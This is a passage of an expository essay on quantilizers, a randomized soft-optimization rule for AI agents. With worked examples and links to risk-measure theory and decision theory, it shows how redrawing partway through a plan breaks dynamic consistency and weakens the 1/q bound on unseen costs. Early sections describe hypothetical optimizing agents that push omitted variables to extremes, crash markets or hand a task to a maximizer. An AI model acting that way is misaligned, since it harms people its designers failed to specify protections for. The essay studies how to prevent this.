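# Dynamic inconsistency of randomized soft optimizers: what happens when a quantilizer draws its plan again

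## Quantilizers, plans and the terms of dynamic choice

A quantilizer is a decision rule that picks at random from the better part of a trusted set of plans, whereas an ordinary optimizer picks the single best plan. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015 for artificial agents whose written goals leave out some of what their designers care about. Her rule covers one decision, but an agent that acts over time can decide again. If it reapplies the rule partway through a plan, it may abandon that plan and make later choices with probabilities it would not have chosen at the start. Economists and philosophers call a clash between earlier and later choices *dynamic inconsistency*. Much of their work on it concerns people whose wishes change, such as savers, dieters and addicts, but a quantilizer can be dynamically inconsistent even though its goal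 never changes.

Quantilizers are still mostly theoretical. The LessWrong wiki entry *Quantilization* describes them as more a tool for exploring problems than a design anyone could build, and a participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train one is an open question.

### Why not take the best plan?

An expected-utility maximizer scores every plan by the average utility of its possible outcomes and picks the plan with the highest score. Anything the utility function omits has no influence on the choice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose utility function has no term for causing a crash.

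A human trader could work from the same incomplete instructions and do little harm, because the plans that occur to human traders rarely crash markets. The omission matters most for extreme plans. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimization will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a route planner might score a delivery round only by its length in minutes. Every minute of rest for the driver makes the round a minute longer, so the best-scoring round has no rest, though a merely good one might include some.

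*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but optimizing as hard as possible may leave only bad apples to choose from.

An older remedy is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that meets a set threshold. Taylor and colleagues point out that a capable system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a probability of 99.9% might first consider making as many as is physically possible, a plan that meets the threshold. A satisficer might also meet it by building a maximizer and handing over the job, an objection that MIRI takes up. The threshold determines which plans are acceptable but not how the agent chooses among them. Taylor proposed choosing among them at random, with probabilities based on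 a distribution that the designer already trusts, such as the plans that a human would be likely to carry out. If humans would hardly ever hand the job to a maximizer, that plan gets little weight in the random choice too.

### The rule

Taylor posted the central result on 28 September 2015, according to LessWrong's entry, and MIRI announced the full paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, two months later. The paper is in the programme of the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

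A *plan* is a complete course of action. Where the world is random, a plan is a policy, which specifies what to do in every possible case. The *base distribution* $p$ is the trusted distribution over plans, and it assigns probability $p(a)$ to plan $a$. The agent ranks plans by their estimated utility $u(a)$. The *fraction* $q$, greater than 0 and at most 1, sets how far down the ranking the agent may choose a plan.

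Take a finite set of plans, and let $t$ be the highest utility level such that the plans with $u(a) \ge t$ have a total base probability of at least $q$. Write $G$ for the base probability of all plans strictly above $t$, and $E$ for that of the plans exactly at $t$. The quantilizer chooses plan $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a)=\begin{cases} \dfrac{p(a)}{q} & \text{if } u(a)>t,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q-G}{E}\cdot\dfrac{p(a)}{q} & \text{if } u(a)=t,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } u(a)<t.\end{cases}$$

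The middle line covers the plans at the threshold $t$. Plans above $t$ use up $G$ of the fraction $q$, and the plans at $t$ share the remaining $q-G$ in proportion to their base probabilities. The probabilities add up to $G/q+(q-G)/q=1$. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a paper about which decision rules lead to power-seeking, settles ties in the same way.

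A quantilizer uses the plans' expected utilities only to rank them. Doubling the best plan's lead over the second-best therefore doesn't change the lottery. Accordingly, Jermyn (2022) requires only an ordering over outputs when he restates Taylor's definition in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*.

Suppose there are twenty plans, each with a base probability of 1/20, numbered by estimated utility from 1 (the worst) to 20 (the best). With $q=1/10$, the agent draws plan 19 or plan 20 with equal probability. With $q=1/8$, the top 1/8 of the base distribution also includes half of plan 18's probability, so plans 19 and 20 get $(1/20)/(1/8)=2/5$ each and plan 18 gets the remaining 1/5. With $q=1$, the agent draws from the base distribution itself. With $q=1/20$ or smaller, it always takes plan 20, as a maximizer would.

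### What the lottery guarantees

The division by $q$ does all the work. Each line of the definition gives $\pi(a)\le p(a)/q$, because $(q-G)/E$ is at most 1. For any cost $c(a)\ge 0$ that the utility function missed, it follows that

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

So the expected unseen cost is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the agent drew directly from the base distribution. MIRI gives the figures of at most 10 times for $q=0.1$ and 100 times for $q=0.01$. We can derive this bound without knowing what the cost is or which plans carry it.

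An agent's *amplification* is the largest ratio $\pi(a)/p(a)$ over all plans. For a quantilizer it never exceeds $1/q$. For a maximizer it is one divided by the base probability of the best plan, which can be arbitrarily large. If plan 20 has an unseen harm of 20 and the other plans have none, the expected harm is 1 under the base distribution and 20 for the maximizer. For the quantilizer with $q=1/8$ it is $2/5\times 20=8$, which is exactly the limit of $1/q$ times the base distribution's expected harm. With a thousand equally likely plans and a harm of 1,000 on only the best of them, the expected harm is still 1 under the base distribution and 8 for the quantilizer, but it rises to 1,000 for the maximizer.

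The guarantee's value depends on how safe the base distribution is, because eight times a negligible harm may be tolerable, but eight times a serious one is even worse than the original. Taylor and colleagues say the main problem with the proposal is that the designer needs a distribution whose top 1% will probably solve the task but from which a random draw is still safe. *Embedded Agency* adds that the acceptable level of risk can be adjusted, and that raising it seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. Jermyn is more sceptical, and thinks a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it draws from to exactly the extent that it is more powerful.

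The condition $c(a)\ge 0$ also assumes that whatever the utility function missed is a cost. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, works out what happens without this assumption. If unseen effects can be benefits of any size as well as costs, a quantilizer can lose without limit merely by excluding plans. Suppose plan 3 carries an unseen benefit of 100. An agent that draws from the base distribution gains 5 from it on average, while a quantilizer with $q=1/8$ gains nothing. Only imitation, $q=1$, keeps a guarantee in that setting. If unseen losses are bounded but unseen benefits are not, the best choice is either to imitate or to take the best plan outright, depending on the numbers. Even where every unseen effect is a cost, Carey expects $q=1$ to be the best setting for many utility functions. A smaller $q$ is better when some plans are fairly common under the base distribution and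 also do much better than its average.

Taylor's optimality result treats a plan's unseen effects as a non-negative cost. Among all rules for choosing a plan, random or otherwise, that keep the expected cost within $1/q$ times that of the base distribution for every such cost function, none has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer. If a rule gives some plan more than $1/q$ times its base probability, it breaks the limit when the cost falls on that plan alone. An admissible rule must therefore give each plan $a$ a probability of at most $p(a)/q$. Under these caps, expected utility is highest when the agent gives the best plan as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what the quantilizer does.

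Many other methods keep an agent close to a trusted policy. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem distinguishes Taylor's work from them. According to the theorem, someone who knows only that the trusted policy has a bounded expected loss cannot do better than a quantilizer against the worst case.

Readers new to the rule may wonder why it keeps plan 20 if the omissions cause harm at the top of the ranking. According to an answer to the forum question *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, cutting off the top can be right under a different assumption, namely that the utility estimate deteriorates faster in the region where it is least reliable. Without knowledge of this kind, dropping plan 20 shifts its probability to worse plans and leaves the cap, and therefore the guarantee, unchanged.

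### One cut or many

A designer can apply the cut to whole plans or to single actions as they come up. If an agent takes $n$ actions and makes a cut with fraction $q$ at each, the probability of each action can grow by a factor of $1/q$, so the probability of the whole sequence can grow by a factor of $1/q^n$. For two actions and $q=1/8$, that is a factor of 64, compared with 8 for a single cut over complete sequences.

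Applying the cutoff to each action in turn does no extra harm when the decisions are separate and the harm from a sequence is the sum of the harms from its actions, because each term in the sum keeps its own bound of $1/q$. But when actions are harmful in combination, as two medicines that are safe alone can be, the larger factor applies. MIRI reports that Taylor showed ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

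An agent that draws one complete plan is the natural place to start, because it avoids the compounding. After the agent has taken some steps of its plan, many of the other plans are out of reach, but a set of continuations is still open. The agent's utility ranking is unchanged, and the base distribution, conditional on the steps already taken, still gives each continuation a probability, so the agent can apply its rule again. To *redraw* is to make the quantile cut again, with the same $q$, on the continuations still open. The definition of a quantilizer neither requires nor forbids a redraw.

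### Keeping to a choice over time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice looks well suited to them. An agent avoids one common source of such problems if it is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that the choice it makes on reaching any later point agrees with what it chose for that point at the start. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) likewise calls a consumption plan *effectively consistent* when the consumer does not revise it over time.

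For an agent that randomizes, "agrees" needs spelling out. Let $h$ be a point that the agent may reach, and take the original odds conditional on the plans that lead through $h$:

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{b \text{ through } h}\pi(b)}.$$

The agent is dynamically consistent if, at every $h$ it can reach with positive probability, a fresh choice would give each plan $a$ the probability $\pi(a\mid h)$. This condition is weaker than requiring the agent to keep the plan it drew. A consistent agent could choose again at $h$ and switch from plan 20 to plan 19, but because it would draw from the original conditional distribution, its overall probability of completing each plan would stay the same and the $1/q$ bound would still hold. An agent that violates the condition may complete plans with quite different probabilities, and the proof of the bound covers only the original ones.

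How an agent handles its own inconsistency depends on how much of it the agent foresees and how much weight it gives to the past. A *naive* agent redraws at each step without foreseeing that it will. A *sophisticated* agent foresees its later redraws and takes them into account when choosing now, like a shopper who doesn't buy biscuits because she knows she would eat the whole packet at home. A *resolute* agent carries out the plan it drew because it drew it. In the experiment behind *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) found mostly naive and resolute subjects and very few sophisticated ones.

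Selden and Wei describe consumers who become inconsistent because their tastes change. This can expose them to a Dutch book, a series of deals that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. A quantilizer that redraws keeps the same tastes while its odds change, so it is far from clear that it faces the same danger. Can someone who controls when it redraws, or which offers it meets along the way, exploit it step by step? And does redrawing, or trying to become consistent, push it toward taking plan 20 every time, which its designer chose a lottery to prevent?

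## What changes when the quantile cut is made a second time

Suppose there are again twenty equally likely plans, ten beginning with action A and ten with action B. Three of the A plans have utilities of 12, 11 and 10, one B plan has a utility of 10, and the other sixteen plans have a utility of 0. With $q=0.2$, the quantilizer keeps the best fifth of the base distribution, which is the four good plans, and draws each with probability 1/4. Its expected utility is $(12+11+10+10)/4=10.75$. Its amplification is $(1/4)/(1/20)=5$, the maximum for this $q$.

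Three of the four good plans begin with A, so the agent starts with A three times in four. If it then redraws, it ignores the plan it drew and keeps the best fifth of the ten plans still open. After A, it keeps the plans worth 12 and 11, with equal probability, and drops the A plan worth 10. After B, a fifth is again two plans' worth of probability, but only one of the open plans is good, so that plan gets half of the probability and the nine worthless B plans share the other half.

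| Plan | Base distribution | First draw | After a redraw | Ratio to base after a redraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, worth 12 | 5% | 25% | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| A, worth 11 | 5% | 25% | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| A, worth 10 | 5% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| B, worth 10 | 5% | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Each of nine worthless B plans | 5% | 0 | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| Each of seven worthless A plans | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Redrawing lowers the agent's expected utility from 10.75 to $\tfrac34\times 11.5+\tfrac14\times 5=9.875$ and raises its amplification from 5 to 7.5. The higher amplification makes the agent more exposed to whatever its utility function omits. If the plan worth 12 has an unseen harm of 20 and the other plans have none, the expected harm is 1 under the base distribution, 5 under the first draw and 7.5 with the redraw, which exceeds the maximum of 5 that the designer was counting on when setting $q=0.2$.

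The treatment of ties doesn't affect the expected utility. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, follows Taylor in ordering tied options arbitrarily. Under that rule, a single worthless plan would get all of the spare half after B, but the expected utility would still be 9.875.

A single cut over complete plans can match the redraw on either amplification or expected utility and do better on the other. With $q=2/15$, the single cut has the same amplification of 7.5, but its expected utility is 11.125 instead of 9.875. With $q$ at about 0.218, it has the same expected utility of 9.875, but its amplification is about 4.6 instead of 7.5.

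Whether the redraw lowers expected utility depends on the numbers. After A, it raises the average from 11 to 11.5, but after B it lowers the average from 10 to 5. If the second-best B plan were worth 9 instead of nothing, the first draw would be the same, but a redraw after B would average 9.5 and the overall expected utility would rise to 11. By Taylor's optimality result, no rule with an amplification of 5 or less can beat 10.75, so any redraw that raises expected utility must have an amplification above the $1/q$ limit. Here the amplification again reaches 7.5, and the single cut with that amplification still does slightly better, at 11.125.

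### The remaining fraction

The first cut set a utility threshold of 10. Three of the ten plans still open after A meet it, as does one of the ten still open after B. The *remaining fraction* is the share of open plans that meet the threshold, weighted by the base distribution. It is 0.3 after A and 0.1 after B, but the agent that redraws uses 0.2 in both cases.

We can work out the remaining fraction without looking at individual plans. Let $w(a)$ be the share of plan $a$'s base probability that falls inside the first cut: 1 above the threshold, 0 below it, and possibly something in between for plans exactly at it. Then $\pi(a)=w(a)\,p(a)/q$. Write $p_1(x)$ and $\pi_1(x)$ for the probabilities that the base distribution and the first draw give to a first action $x$. The remaining fraction after $x$ is

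$$r(x)=\frac{1}{p_1(x)}\sum_{a\text{ through }x} w(a)\,p(a)=\frac{1}{p_1(x)}\sum_{a\text{ through }x} q\,\pi(a)=q\,\frac{\pi_1(x)}{p_1(x)}.$$

The formula multiplies $q$ by the probability that the first draw gave the action, then divides by the action's base probability. The result is $0.2\times 0.75/0.5=0.3$ for A and $0.2\times 0.25/0.5=0.1$ for B.

A cut at $r(x)$ instead of $q$ would give every open plan its original conditional probability. After A, a cut at 0.3 keeps the plans worth 12, 11 and 10, each with probability 1/3. After B, a cut at 0.1 keeps the one good plan. An agent could therefore stay consistent by tracking the remaining fraction. With a fixed $q$, the second cut is too strict after actions the first draw favoured and too lax after actions it disfavoured. The agent chose A more often than a human would, which is evidence that good plans are common after A, but a fresh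 cut at 0.2 does not use this evidence.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes a familiar mistake related to this one. An agent whose planning horizon moves forward over time, like a manager who always plans for the next twelve months, is also inconsistent, whereas an agent with a fixed end date is not. A fixed $q$ resembles the moving horizon because "the best fifth" means the best fifth of the options open now, which is a different standard from the one the agent started with.

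### Too strict on average

The errors after A and B do not cancel, because the agent goes more often where the remaining fraction is larger. Weighted by the agent's own probabilities, the average of $r(x)$ in the example is $\tfrac34\times 0.3+\tfrac14\times 0.1=0.25$, so a cut at 0.2 is on average too strict. The errors would cancel if the agent took its actions at their base rates, because the average of $r(x)$ weighted by $p_1$ is always $q$. In the example, this average is $\tfrac12\times 0.3+\tfrac12\times 0.1=0.2$.

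Since fractions multiply from step to step, logarithms are the natural scale for the size of the error. Taking the logarithm of $r(x)/q$ and averaging over the agent's first action gives

$$\sum_x \pi_1(x)\log_2\frac{r(x)}{q}=\sum_x \pi_1(x)\log_2\frac{\pi_1(x)}{p_1(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of $\pi_1$ from $p_1$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, given in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. (The logarithm is concave, so $\sum\pi_1\log_2(p_1/\pi_1)$ is at most $\log_2\sum p_1$, which is at most 0.) The error is therefore always toward strictness, unless the first draw left the probabilities of the first action exactly as they were in the base distribution.

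For A and B the divergence is $0.75\log_2 1.5+0.25\log_2 0.5$, or about 0.19 bits, which is a factor of $2^{0.19}\approx 1.14$. The geometric mean of the remaining fraction is therefore about 0.228, compared with the 0.2 the agent uses.

A cut that keeps one fifth of the base distribution performs $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits of selection. In the first draw, 0.19 of these bits went into choosing A or B, which left an average of 2.13 bits for choosing among continuations. When the agent cuts again at 0.2, it can apply up to 2.32 bits to the continuations, because it does not subtract the 0.19 bits already used to choose A or B.

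The error of 0.19 bits would have been much larger if the four good plans had been the only ones beginning with some action C. The first draw would then have chosen C with certainty, compared with a base probability of 0.2, so the choice would have used up all 2.32 bits and the remaining fraction would have been 1. A consistent agent would then draw from all four plans in proportion to their base probabilities, while an agent that redrew would always take the best one.

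### The same correction in the theory of risk

Economists and computer scientists also found the remaining-fraction rule while studying risk. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average outcome in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, and a cautious investor or robot might try to maximize it. A quantilizer's expected utility is the same kind of average, taken over the best fraction $q$ of the base distribution.

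*Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) notes that when the objective is an average over a tail, a strategy for tomorrow that is optimal today is no longer optimal when tomorrow comes. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about agents that maximize a quantile of their results, such as the median. The later part of a policy that is best for the whole task may not be best for the rest of the task alone. Like a quantilizer's criterion, maximizing a quantile requires only a ranking of outcomes.

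*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) distinguishes three ways to extend CVaR over time. In the *fixed* version, the agent looks at the same tail fraction $\alpha$ of its future at every stage. This corresponds to redrawing with the same $q$ and is not time-consistent. In the *precommitted* version, the agent always judges risk from its starting point, which requires it to adjust $\alpha$ as it goes. In the *nested* version, the agent also applies the same $\alpha$ at every stage, but to values that already include its later evaluations. This makes it time-consistent and, in the paper's simulations, far more cautious.

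Their precommitted agent adjusts its level by the rule derived above. In one of their problems, the agent gets a single reward if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the run. Starting from $\alpha=0.3$, they report later levels of 0.26 and 0.22. Counting cases gives the same values. The worst 30% of cases includes the 5% in which the run ends at the first step. If the agent survives that step, 95 percentage points of cases remain, and 25 of them are in the worst 30%, so the new level is $25/95\approx 0.26$. Repeating the calculation for the next step gives $(0.263-0.05)/0.95\approx 0.22$.

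Another of their simulations shows how the adjustment changes behaviour. An agent has to reach a goal without falling into a pit of lava. The precommitted agent takes a riskier route at first and then keeps further from the lava, since every step it survives lowers its $\alpha$. Gagne and Dayan call this an inverted "house money" effect, after the gambler who takes more risks with winnings. For the quantilizer, which selects from the best tail, a favoured action raises the remaining fraction, so a consistent agent should become less selective after A.

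Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, restate the general result, which they credit to Pflug and Pichler. The CVaR of a whole task is a weighted average of the CVaRs from each possible next state, and the level for each state is $\alpha$ times the state's weight, divided by its actual probability. With actions in place of states and the agent's own odds $\pi_1$ as the weights, this level is $q\,\pi_1(x)/p_1(x)$. The best 0.3 of the A plans average 11 and the best 0.1 of the B plans average 10, so the weighted average is $\tfrac34\times 11+\tfrac14\times 10=10.75$, which is the original expected utility.

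Later work uses the same update. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) multiplies the risk level by a probability ratio at each new state. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) extends the method to mixtures of tail averages, updating each risk level in the mixture and the weights on the levels. So a designer who was unsure about $q$ and mixed several values would have to update both the values and their weights.

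Hau and colleagues also warn that the decomposition, which is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, can fail when an algorithm uses it to search for the best policy, however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels. Several published algorithms used it this way. The search has to choose an action for each state and level before it knows which levels apply, and the best actions for the separate levels may not combine into one policy. This problem doesn't arise for the quantilizer in the twenty-plan example, because the base distribution serves as the fixed policy and the agent only needs to find its best tail.

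The more important difference is what the weights mean. A cautious investor uses them only in calculations, and outcomes still occur at their usual rates. A quantilizer acts with the probabilities $\pi_1$, so if it gets the fraction wrong, it misjudges its prospects and also completes different plans.

### A changed plan and changed odds

In the twenty-plan example, the agent ends up with the plan it first drew with probability only 3/8. If it first drew the plan worth 12, the plan worth 11, or the B plan worth 10, it keeps that plan half of the time. If it first drew the A plan worth 10, it never keeps it. The four plans are equally likely to be drawn first, so the overall probability is $\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+0+\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac38$.

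So the agent abandons its plan with probability 5/8, but much of this is harmless. With probability 1/4 it swaps between the plans worth 12 and 11. Swaps in the two directions are equally likely, so they leave the odds of completing either plan unchanged. The remaining 3/8 changes the odds. With probability 1/4 the agent had drawn the A plan worth 10 and moves to one worth 12 or 11, and with probability 1/8 it had drawn the good B plan and moves to a worthless one.

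The agent can also change plans without changing its probability of completing each one. Suppose the A plan worth 10 trades places with a worthless B plan. Ten plans still begin with each action, but the good ones are now worth 12 and 11 under A and 10 and 10 under B. The first draw now takes A and B with probability 1/2 each, as the base distribution does, and the remaining fraction is 0.2 after either. A redraw at 0.2 keeps both of the good plans that are still open. The agent switches to the other one half of the time, but it still completes each of the four good plans with probability 1/4, so its expected utility and amplification are unchanged and it is dynamically consistent.

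If an agent always completes the plan it drew, it completes plans with exactly the odds of the first draw. Switching plans does not necessarily change those odds, so a test that only counts how often an agent departs from its announced plan will exaggerate the problem. The guarantee depends on how often the agent completes each plan over many runs. The switches could still matter to someone who inspected the drawn plan and approved that one in particular.

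A mismatch between $q$ and the remaining fraction doesn't always change the odds either. If the three good A plans all had a utility of 11, they would make up 0.3 of the open continuations after A. A cut at 0.2 would not favor any of them, so each would keep its conditional probability of 1/3. The odds also stay the same when only one continuation is left. For the odds to change after some action, the best-scoring continuations must make up less than the larger of $q$ and $r(x)$.

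### Repeated cuts

A plan with $n$ actions leaves room for $n$ cuts: one at the start and one more before each later action. Each cut gives every open plan at most $1/q$ times its current base probability. It therefore also gives the next action at most $1/q$ times that action's base probability, since an action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the plans that go through it. The agent's overall probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so

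$$\frac{\text{probability that the agent completes } a}{p(a)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i}{q}\;\le\;\frac{1}{q^{\,n}},$$

where $r_i$ is the remaining fraction that the $i$th cut leaves after the $i$th action. For the plan worth 12, the first factor is $0.3/0.2=1.5$ and the second is $1/0.2=5$, which gives the 7.5 in the table. With two cuts at 0.2, the limit is 25.

This is the same limit as for an agent that makes a separate cut on each action. Drawing complete plans protects the $1/q$ bound only if the agent doesn't redraw or redraws with the right fraction.

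How close an agent gets to the limit depends on which steps separate the good plans from the bad ones. Three steps with five equally likely actions at each make 125 plans, and $q$ is again 0.2. If one first action leads to the 25 best plans, one action after that leads to the best five of those, and the last action picks out the best, then each cut multiplies the best plan's probability by 5. After three cuts, the agent takes that plan every time, and its amplification is $125=1/q^3$. At the other extreme, if only the last action matters, the first two actions keep their base probabilities and the amplification never exceeds 5. Real tasks presumably lie in between. Redrawing is more dangerous in a task where early choices, such as which company to buy, decide most of the result than in one where every early choice leaves plenty of good endings.

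How worrying the limit is also depends on the kind of cost. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* studies a case in which the unseen cost is a penalty on the reward at each step, which generalizes repeated games with independent costs. The setting is a Markov decision process, where the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In this case, there is always an optimal policy of this cautious kind that needs no record of how the agent reached its current state, and it can be computed in polynomial time. The twenty-plan example also allows harm from combinations of actions, so the agent's earlier actions matter.

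An agent could also cut at a fixed utility level instead of a fixed fraction. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines a quantilizing agent with a threshold $\delta$ that the designer supplies, and it leaves open when an agent could instead adapt the threshold as it interacts with its environment. In the twenty-plan example, cutting again at utility 10 after A or B reproduces the original odds. Choosing a new threshold to keep the best fifth of the plans still open changes those odds, so an agent that adapts its threshold would have to avoid doing this.

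### News from a random world

In the twenty-plan example, the agent's own action was the only event between the two cuts, and each plan's utility stayed the same. In a random world, the agent also receives new information between cuts, which can change how the plans rank.

A plan is then a policy, and Carey scores policies by their return over a whole episode. For example, a courier must cross a river by a bridge that is open nine days in ten. A policy consists of a route for days when the bridge is open and a detour for days when it is shut. The base distribution picks one of five routes and one of five detours, independently and uniformly. One route and one detour are worth 10, and the others are worth nothing. With $q=0.2$, the agent keeps the best five of the 25 policies by average utility.

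All five have the good route, since that alone is worth an average of 9. They differ only in the detour, which is good in just one of them. The agent's expected utility is $0.9\times 10+0.1\times 2=9.2$. On most days it has no reason to change anything, but on a day when the bridge is shut, four of the five policies prescribe a worthless detour. If the agent makes the cut again that day, it ranks the policies by what they achieve with the bridge shut and finds that the best fifth is the set with the good detour. With probability 4/5, it then rejects the policy it drew.

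The news about the bridge doesn't rule out any policies, so the share that meets the original threshold is still exactly 0.2, and the remaining-fraction rule leaves the agent's fraction unchanged. An agent that corrected only its fraction, and ranked the policies again, would still switch.

An expected-utility maximizer choosing among the same 25 policies would not have this problem. It would pick the policy with both the good route and the good detour, and would have no reason to switch on any day. If that policy had a poor continuation in a case that could arise, replacing the continuation with a better one would raise the average, so the policy would not have been the best. A quantilizer accepts policies that are good on average, and such a policy can fail in a rare case. The rarer the case, the less it affects the ranking. If the bridge were shut one day in a million, the first cut would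 leave the choice of detour to the base distribution.

Redrawing raises the expected utility from 9.2 to 10, which would be impossible within the $1/q$ limit on complete policies. The agent now always behaves like the one policy that has both the good route and the good detour. That policy has a base probability of 1/25, so the amplification over policies is 25. But an unseen cost usually depends on what the courier actually does that day, not on what it would have done if the bridge had been in a different state. The agent picks the good route on open days, and the good detour on days when the bridge is shut, each with five times its base probability. For such costs, the expected cost is therefore still at most five times that of the base distribution.

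So redrawing in response to news can be an improvement, at least when the agent has not yet acted on its first draw. If it has, the factors multiply as before. If the courier had already packed luggage that the first draw made 1.5 times as likely as usual, redrawing at the bridge could bring the factor to 7.5. When the harm depends on the whole policy, for instance because a thief reads the courier's instructions in advance, the factor is again the full 25.

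One way to avoid re-ranking is to rank complete courses of events, including the chance events, instead of policies. Each course of events has a definite total reward that later news can't change. In the project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb considers an agent that imitates the trusted distribution conditional on a total reward above some threshold. He thinks that cutting over whole policies is infeasible to implement when a system has to break the result down into probabilities for single actions. But he also points out that an agent ranking courses of events controls only its own actions, so in a random world it can't sample those courses with the intended probabilities, and its policy becomes risk-seeking or risk-avoiding depending on the situation.

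For example, suppose an agent has two equally likely options, one worth 8 for certain and the other a coin flip between 0 and 10. With a threshold of 9, the only qualifying outcome is winning the coin flip, so the agent always gambles, even though the gamble averages only 5. If the coin flip is instead between 0 and 30 and the threshold is 5, the certain option always qualifies and the gamble qualifies half of the time. The agent then chooses the certain 8 twice as often as the gamble, even though the gamble averages 15. As Kolb notes, such an agent also has to remember the reward it has collected so far, because how much more it needs depends on that amount.

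## Why a lottery was chosen, and whether the reason outlives the draw

People also sometimes choose a lottery on purpose, and economists disagree about whether they have any reason to respect the result once they know it. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the best-known example. A mother has one treat that she can't divide between her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright.

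The mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then points out that his mother can either give Abigail the treat for certain or toss a coin again. He argues that she should toss again, because she has just shown that she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat for certain. If she agrees and Benjamin wins, Abigail can use the same argument, and nobody ever eats the treat. The mother refuses, because Benjamin has had his chance.

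The mother values the coin toss more than either of its results, at least if a result consists only of who gets the treat. An expected-utility maximizer could never do this, because it values a toss at the average of its two results, and an average can't be higher than both.

Benjamin's argument relies on *consequentialism* in the economist Peter Hammond's sense, which requires a choice to depend only on the outcomes still open. Machina rejects this requirement. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that, for Machina, a risk someone has already borne is gone in the sense that she has consumed it, but it can still matter to her next choice. She should therefore keep comparing complete lotteries, including the branches that didn't happen. The mother's options are then to accept the result of a single toss or to toss again if Benjamin loses,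 and the second favours Benjamin.

### When a past risk still matters

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, calculate that if a second toss follows only when the first goes against Benjamin, his overall chance is 3/4 and Abigail's is 1/4. They suggest that a chance of getting something is valuable in itself, and that a half chance of it can be worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. Suppose, for illustration, that a chance $x$ of the treat is worth $\sqrt{x}$ to a child. Giving the treat to one child outright is then worth 1 in total. A single toss is worth $2\sqrt{1/2}\approx 1.41$, and the second toss lowers this to $\sqrt{3/4}+\sqrt{1/4}\approx 1.37$.

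If the mother tossed again whatever the first result, each child would still have a 1/2 chance, so the second toss would be pointless but fair. Like a quantilizer that swaps two equally likely plans, she would change the result without changing the odds. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, from the philosopher Nissan-Rozen, that rules out even this second toss because the treat belongs to the winner once the coin has landed.

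The mother isn't strongly tempted to ignore the coin, because she doesn't mind which child wins. Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a case with more temptation, in which someone can give a good to Robbie or toss a coin between two other people at a small loss to whoever wins. She prefers the toss because it is fairer, but once the coin has landed, she could avoid the loss by giving the good to Robbie. A consequentialist who foresaw this would skip the toss and give Robbie the good from the start. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people often settle things by tossing coins. In their view, the toss benefits both people by giving them a chance, and the benefit remains however the coin lands, unless she ignores the result. She therefore still has a reason to respect it.

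They don't think every past risk matters in this way. Lotito describes an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which someone draws a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a prize announced in advance. A white ball gives a choice between \$1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of \$5 million. Many people choose between lotteries with these odds as if they planned to take the certain million when the orange prize is also \$1 million, but to gamble when it is nothing.

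Once a white ball is drawn, the person can't win the orange prize, whatever they choose. Someone who follows Machina still lets what that prize would have been affect their choice. Bradley and Stefánsson find this hard to justify, because a person who wants to avoid risk can now avoid all risk by taking the million. So whether a past risk should affect a later choice depends on why the person cared about the risk, and the same is true of a quantilizer's draw.

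### A game against an unseen cost

We can describe the quantilizer's reason for drawing at random as a game. The agent chooses the odds $\pi$ of drawing each plan, and an imaginary opponent who knows these odds assigns a cost $c(a)\ge 0$ to each plan $a$. The opponent can choose any such costs whose expected value under the base distribution is at most 1. Each unit of cost lowers the agent's utility by a fixed *cost rate* $\eta$. The opponent gains whatever the agent loses, so the game is zero-sum. The game is useful even if nobody is plotting against the agent, because the opponent is only a way of finding the worst case.

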